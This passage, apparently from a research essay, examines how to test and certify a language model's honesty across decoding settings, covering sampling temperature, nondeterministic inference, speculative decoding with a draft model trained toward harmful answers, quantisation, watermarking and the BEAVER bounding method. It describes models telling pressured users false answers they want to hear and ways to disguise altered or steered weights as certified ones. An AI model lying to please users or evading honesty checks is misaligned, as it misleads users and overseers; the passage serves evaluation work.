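| C | 10,000 | 10,000 | A mistaken belief |

Model C gives by far the most false answers but may be perfectly honest. Model B is the only one whose errors depend on what the user wants to hear. A test that uses a single greedy answer would probably show no difference between A and B.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) offers a test for errors like C's. It calls an error self-consistent if greedy decoding and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all give the same wrong answer. Fifteen samples can show a strong tendency but can't rule out other answers, since the model could still give a different one up to 18% of the time.

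Testers can also check whether repeated errors resemble each other. In *NovelAPIBench*, between 38% and 53% of the tasks with any failure showed more than one type of failure across five samples. Shuffling the failure types among tasks raised the share to between 61% and 80%, so failures on the same task tended to be more alike than chance would predict. Testers could run the same comparison on false statements. If a model keeps giving the same wrong city in answer to a question, especially the city the user hoped for, chance is unlikely to explain the errors.

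### The argument over deterministic inference

Even greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable in practice. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can vary slightly with the order of addition, which can depend on which other users' requests are being processed at the same time. When two tokens are almost tied, these tiny differences can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then be different. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, treats this as a bug and has redesigned the calculations so that the same prompt always produces identical output.

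In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic decoding is the wrong default. They think producing identical text on every run matters less than keeping the distribution of answers and their meaning stable. A system that always returns the same harmless answer can look safe even though its weights give harmful answers a substantial probability. If that probability is 1%, one greedy answer may not reveal it, but 16 samples would include at least one harmful answer about 15% of the time.

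That arithmetic is sound, but some of the evidence from Joshi and colleagues is weaker than it looks. In one comparison, a distilled DeepSeek model gives harmful answers to 3% of attack prompts under greedy decoding. With eight samples per prompt, it gives at least one harmful answer to 28%. Joshi and colleagues describe these results as simulations, so the figures illustrate the argument but add little support for it.

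The two goals are also easier to reconcile than the paper's title suggests. A tester can sample at a temperature of 1 and record the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. If the calculations are deterministic, the tester can then repeat any draw exactly, and can still explore the distribution by using a thousand different seeds. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is essential for debugging, regression tests and audits of past behaviour, but they object to using a single deterministic answer as a measure of safety.

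*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how repeatable answers are by sending 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at a temperature of 1.

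Some of this variation came from the machines and the judge. At a temperature of 0, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same text for all five seeds on only 17.6% of requests. Even when the five texts were identical, the judge labelled them differently on 5.8% of those requests. The judge was a language model, probably sampling at a temperature of 1.

Larsen recommends one sample per prompt with greedy decoding and three or more at higher temperatures, but this advice suits a narrower purpose than finding rare failures. In the tests behind it, the label of one greedy answer from Llama matched the majority label of five greedy answers 98.7% of the time, which only shows that greedy decoding is consistent. Majority labels also hide rare failures, since a model that gives harmful help 10% of the time will usually be labeled "refusal".

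### A test that covers more than one setting

A practical honesty test could have two stages, one to search widely for lies and another to measure rare ones. The sizes below are suggestions for testing one model.

| | Search | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 facts, each with a neutral and a pressured prompt in five wordings | 20 pressured prompts and their neutral versions |
| Decoder | Temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, without truncation | The setting that users get, and the one with the most lies in the search |
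| Answers per prompt | Three at temperature 0 and ten at each of the others | 1,000 at each setting |
| Total | 66,000 | 80,000 |

The total is under 5% of the 3.13 million answers that Angell and colleagues drew from each model. The intermediate temperatures are necessary because a model can behave worst between the extremes, as DeepSeek did in the insider-trading sweep. The wordings should vary details that should not matter, such as names and the order of options, but keep the same reason to lie.

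Testers should establish each belief once, from the neutral answers in the search, and use it at every setting. If they measured beliefs separately at each temperature, the greater randomness at higher temperatures could lead them to record "no belief" more often, which would make the model look more honest. A reasonable rule is to record a belief only when at least 90% of the neutral answers agree, and to leave the other facts out of the lying rate.

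For the measurement stage, half of the prompts should be the worst ones from the search, and half should be chosen at random from those that produced no lies. Every answer should be new and come from a separate conversation, because reusing the search answers would exaggerate the lie rates on prompts chosen for their lies. Testing 20 pressured prompts at two settings gives 40 upper bounds on the lie rate. For all 40 to hold together with 95% confidence, the bound for a prompt that produces no lies in a thousand answers at one setting is 0.67%.

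The published results should include:

- the average lying rate at each temperature, with a margin of error based on the 200 facts, since fifty answers about one fact are not fifty independent tests
- the rate and upper bound for each prompt in the measurement stage, next to the rate of false answers to its neutral version
- the shares of evasive answers, unreadable answers and facts without a recorded belief
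- the judge's error rates on known lies and known honest answers from the same model, and the number of flagged answers that people checked
- the exact model version, system prompt, decoder settings, seeds and hardware.

A team that can test only one decoding setting should test the one its users get and sample several answers to each prompt, even if greedy decoding would give a less noisy score.

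## What would a certificate of honesty have to cover?

People would use a certificate of honesty to judge later behaviour that nobody has tested, so its issuer has to state whether it covers a file of weights, those weights with a specified range of decoders, or a running service.

| | Weights file | Weights with stated decoders | Running service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claim means | The model stays honest however anyone decodes from it | The lying rate stays below a limit at every setting in the range | The lying rate in the answers users receive stays below a limit |
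| Evidence needed | No test could be enough | Tests throughout the range, including its worst setting | Repeated samples from the live service and a record of its configuration |
| What would void it | Any change to the weights | Any change to the weights, or use outside the range | Any change to the model, decoder, system prompt, reasoning settings or filters that could alter answers |

Certifying a weights file alone as honest would be too strong a claim, because anyone who has the file can write a decoder that always outputs "Sydney". An issuer could instead certify the file's probabilities at a temperature of 1, but that is a claim about the weights combined with one decoder.

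A stated range of settings suits downloadable weights best. An issuer might certify a model for temperatures from 0 to 1 and top-p from 0.9 to 1, without steering or a second model. The certificate should include the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single number. Without it, somebody could double every number in the output matrix, or store a steering vector in a bias term, and still present the file as the certified model. A user could still raise the temperature to 3, but the certificate would no longer apply.

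A running service includes more than weights and a decoder. When Claude Fable 5.2's safety filters decline a request, customers can have it sent to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, so answers from one service can come from three sets of weights. Fable 5.2 also defaults to high reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's MASK score by about ten points, so a certificate for a service should specify the effort level.

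### Who controls the decoder?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use any decoder, including ones the developer never tested. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have lost most of that choice on recent models.

Anthropic restricted developers' control over sampling settings in stages. It told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accepted a temperature or a top-p threshold but not both. Claude Opus 4.7, launched on 16 April 2026, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the same restriction for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.

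OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. The guide covers GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 but not the newer GPT-6.2.

| Models | What a customer can set |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Temperature or top-p, but not both |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Only the default temperature, top-p and top-k |
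| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | None of the three, and reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Temperature and top-p, but only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Neither, because reasoning is always on |

A tester can therefore vary GPT-6.1 Terra's temperature only by switching off the reasoning that most users get by default. The tests would then cover a different configuration from the one in normal use.

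Intermediaries can hide these limits. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A tester could request eleven temperatures, get eleven nearly identical lying rates, and conclude that temperature makes no difference, even though every answer used the same temperature. A simple check is to compare how much the answers vary at requested temperatures of 0 and 1. If they vary equally, the setting is probably being ignored.

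### What a fixed decoder does to testing

If customers can't change the decoder, someone certifying the service needs to test only the setting the service uses. The two-stage test proposed earlier needs 66,000 answers to search four temperatures and 80,000 to measure rare lies at two settings. With one setting, it needs 20,000 for the search and 40,000 for the measurement.

However, a fixed decoder also makes it harder for outsiders to learn where a model's honesty comes from. They can't repeat the temperature sweep that exposed DeepSeek's insider trading, so they can't tell whether the weights rarely produce lies or a favourable temperature setting suppresses them. Without token probabilities, they also can't measure the model's calibration directly or use importance sampling to estimate the rate of very rare lies. Fable 5.2 rejects requests that supply the opening words of its answer, which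 rules out experiments that give the model the first token of a true answer.

Lies that appear only at temperatures other than the default don't affect current customers, but they become relevant if the provider changes the default or uses the same weights in another product. Lowering a hidden temperature from 1 to 0.5 would make answers less varied, but outsiders could detect the change only by repeating the same tests and comparing results. It would be better for the provider to log every change to the default and give auditors private access with adjustable settings and token probabilities.

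### Why temperature 0 does not fix the text

Greedy decoding can still give different answers to the same prompt, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010.

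The main cause of varying answers is server load. The number of requests that a server processes together, called the batch size, rises and falls with demand and affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), rejects the common explanation that answers vary because many processors work at once and finish in an unpredictable order. The calculation for a token usually contains no step where the finishing order matters.

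*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a summary by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports that sending the same request 1,000 times produced 80 different answers. Redesigning the calculations so that their results didn't depend on batch size made every answer match, but added about 34% overhead.

This matters most when a truthful opening and a false one are almost equally likely. The model might then lie or tell the truth depending on how busy the server is, even though the decoder appears unchanged. An issuer can either require the redesigned calculations or run the tests under realistic load. An issuer that chooses the tests should guarantee a lying rate rather than identical text.

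### A second model inside the server

Speculative decoding makes a service faster by adding a small draft model. The draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them together, which takes less time than writing them one by one. A dishonest draft model might seem likely to make the service less honest, but the standard checking rule prevents this. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the target model gives it probability p, the server accepts the proposed token with probability

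min(1, p/q)

When speculative decoding rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the target model assigns a higher probability than the draft model does, each with a chance proportional to the difference.

Suppose the target gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30%, while a poor draft model gives Canberra 40% and Sydney 60%. The server accepts every "Canberra" proposal, which accounts for 40% of draws. It accepts half of the "Sydney" proposals, or 30% of draws, and replaces the rest with "Canberra". The final split is 70 to 30, as the target's weights specify. A poor draft model slows the service because the server rejects more of its proposals, but it doesn't change the final probabilities.

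Some services use a looser rule called typical acceptance, which keeps any proposed token that has a high enough probability under the target model. This can change the output distribution. At a temperature of 0, though, both rules come close to accepting only the target model's most probable token.

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether real software follows this theory. The main experiment used three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models and 953 prompts, including harmful requests, tests of bias, multiple-choice questions and 50 TruthfulQA questions. It compared the answers each target model gave alone with those it gave when paired with a draft model under both acceptance rules, for 16,783 samples in total.

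With the strict rule, 90.7% of 2,859 paired answers were identical character for character. Kadadekar attributes the remaining differences to rounding, and only ten of them changed the safety score. Of 27 comparisons between average scores, 25 passed a test for equivalence within 3 percentage points. In the other two, both scores were perfect, so there was no difference between them, but the statistical method does not work in that case.

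The most demanding test used a draft model that Kadadekar had trained to prefer harmful answers. Alone, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary one. With the same Llama target, all 4,006 answers were identical whichever of the two draft models was used. Using a draft model stored in 4-bit numbers also changed nothing.

This is good evidence that the tested software checks draft tokens correctly at a temperature of 0. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because TruthfulQA doesn't pressure models to lie and 50 questions are too few to detect a small change. Kadadekar puts the smallest reliably detectable effect at 7.4 to 8.3 points per model pair, well above the 3-point margin. The experiment also didn't test higher temperatures, where loose acceptance could let the draft model influence the answer. A 70-billion-parameter target was run only with the draft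 model, so that run can't show whether the result holds for larger models.

### When the number format changes

The number format had a larger effect than the draft model. When Kadadekar switched the calculations from fp16 to bf16, a less precise 16-bit format, only 36% to 53% of answers stayed identical. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives those figures as the share that changed. TruthfulQA scores changed by −0.7, +2.3 and −2.4 points for the three model pairs. Kadadekar counts all three as equivalent within 3 points, but with only 50 different questions, the true differences could easily be larger.

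Quantisation goes further by storing the weights themselves in fewer bits, to save memory and speed up calculations. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit number only 16. If those 16 values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.31 becomes 0.33. The changes are small, but together they shift the logits. If two tokens' logits are 0.05 apart, a shift of 0.1 in one of them can reverse which token greedy decoding picks.

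Quantisation replaces the numbers that make up the model, though operators often treat it as a detail of serving. A certificate for the original file therefore shouldn't cover a quantised copy without new tests. Kadadekar says quantisation can change truthfulness while general quality stays the same, but cites no evidence for this and didn't compare quantised and unquantised versions of a target model. An issuer would need to run the same neutral and pressured prompts on both versions.

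### A legal rule that changes the decoder

Legal requirements can change a decoder after a model's release. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required AI providers in its market to mark generated content. To comply, Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text with a statistical pattern that people with the right key can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method changes only the source of randomness. The decoder chooses between suitable words using a secret key and the few preceding words instead of an arbitrary random number.

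On 3 November, Anthropic listed the watermark for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were already released. The watermark changed their decoders without requiring a change to their weights. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, non-default sampling settings can weaken the watermark in older models that still accept them, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

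The watermark probably has little effect on average honesty. Anthropic found no impact on the content or readability of Claude's text, and Google DeepMind, which developed the technique, found no significant difference in users' ratings of Gemini. The watermark also has little effect on word choice when only one word is right. But neither company reported measuring lying, and some false answers arise where the model assigns similar probabilities to several words, so the watermark can affect which one is chosen.

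A more practical concern is that the watermark can make repeated tests redundant. Suppose the weights give Sydney a 26% chance, and the same key and preceding words always lead to the same choice. The model might then name Sydney every time for one wording of the question and never for another. The rate could still average 26% over many wordings, but a thousand requests with one wording would give only one independent draw, as with a stored answer. Testers can reduce this risk by using more wordings, and a provider could let auditors run the same prompts without the watermark.

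### Calculating a bound instead of sampling

Sampling can give a probable limit on how often a model lies, but there is always some chance that the sample was lucky. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits that don't depend on luck. It uses the model's next-token probabilities to explore possible answers to one prompt, starting with the most probable. A fixed rule, called an oracle, classifies each complete answer as acceptable or not.

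Suppose the rule rejects answers that name Sydney as Australia's capital. After one calculation, BEAVER finds that the complete answer "Canberra" has a probability of 70% and the complete answer "Sydney" 20%. The remaining 10% belongs to answers that begin with "The". The chance of an acceptable answer must then lie between 70% and 80%, depending on how those answers end. Next, BEAVER explores "The" and finds acceptable endings worth 6%, rejected ones worth 3% and unfinished ones worth 1%. The limits narrow to 76% and 77%. In general,

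lower limit = probability of answers known to be acceptable

upper limit = 1 − probability of answers known to be unacceptable

The limits are valid no matter when the search stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always exploring the most probable unfinished text is the fastest way to resolve every text above a chosen probability.

A later revision of the paper reports tests of five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. A prompt counts as risky if the model has more than a 10% chance of giving an unacceptable answer. For toxic language, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same computing budget. For Llama 3.3 70B, BEAVER certified 279 of 300 prompts as risky, and the sampling method certified 34.

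That comparison makes sampling look worse than it is. The competing method adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers it draws, and one long answer may have a tiny probability. A tester who counted failures instead would do much better. If four of ten random answers are toxic, the true rate is above 10% with 95% confidence. On average, toxic answers made up at least 76% of Llama's probability, so ten draws would usually be enough. BEAVER's advantage is certainty, which an issuer may value when a statistical error would have serious consequences.

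On insecure code, the method also couldn't classify 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts as risky or safe, depending on the model, even though answers were limited to 32 tokens. Longer answers have far more possible continuations. A prompt counts as "safe" here if its failure rate is at most 10%, a threshold far too high for most certificates of honesty.

Wadhwa and colleagues describe the result as a certificate about the weights and suggest that developers include it in model cards, but it covers the weights only at a temperature of 1 without truncation. The same search could use probabilities adjusted for another temperature or for top-p, but each setting would need its own limits. Outsiders can't run the search on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't provide token probabilities.

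Models that reason before answering pose a further problem, because BEAVER can't explore all their possible reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sampled lines of reasoning and calculated limits for the answer that followed each one. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer still qualified as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would miss these failures.

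### Why truth is harder to specify than a format

BEAVER's oracle can be any program that reads a complete answer and always gives the same verdict on it. This works well for rules such as "the answer contains none of these 3,294 email addresses" or "the answer is valid computer code", but less well for truth. A program that rejects every mention of Sydney would also reject "Sydney is not the capital", while one that looks for the exact sentence "Sydney is the capital" would miss a paraphrase. Many questions also have answers that change over time. A language model can judge more flexibly, but the limits then describe how often the judge approves of an answer, rightly or wrongly.

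Honesty poses a deeper problem because it also depends on what the model believes. Suppose two models say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, one out of ignorance and the other to flatter the user. A program that reads only the answer has to give both models the same verdict, even if it can detect that the answer is wrong.

An issuer could get around this by applying the same factual rule to two prompts. Suppose BEAVER shows that a model names Canberra at least 95% of the time when the question is neutral, but at most 40% of the time when the user hopes to hear Sydney. Pressure has then lowered the rate by at least 55 percentage points, which sampling luck can't explain. This doesn't prove an intention to deceive, and someone still has to check that the pressured prompt adds no real evidence and doesn't ask for fiction. Because the result covers only one fact and one pair of prompts,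 a useful certificate would need many such pairs, chosen at random from a much larger set that the developer hadn't seen.
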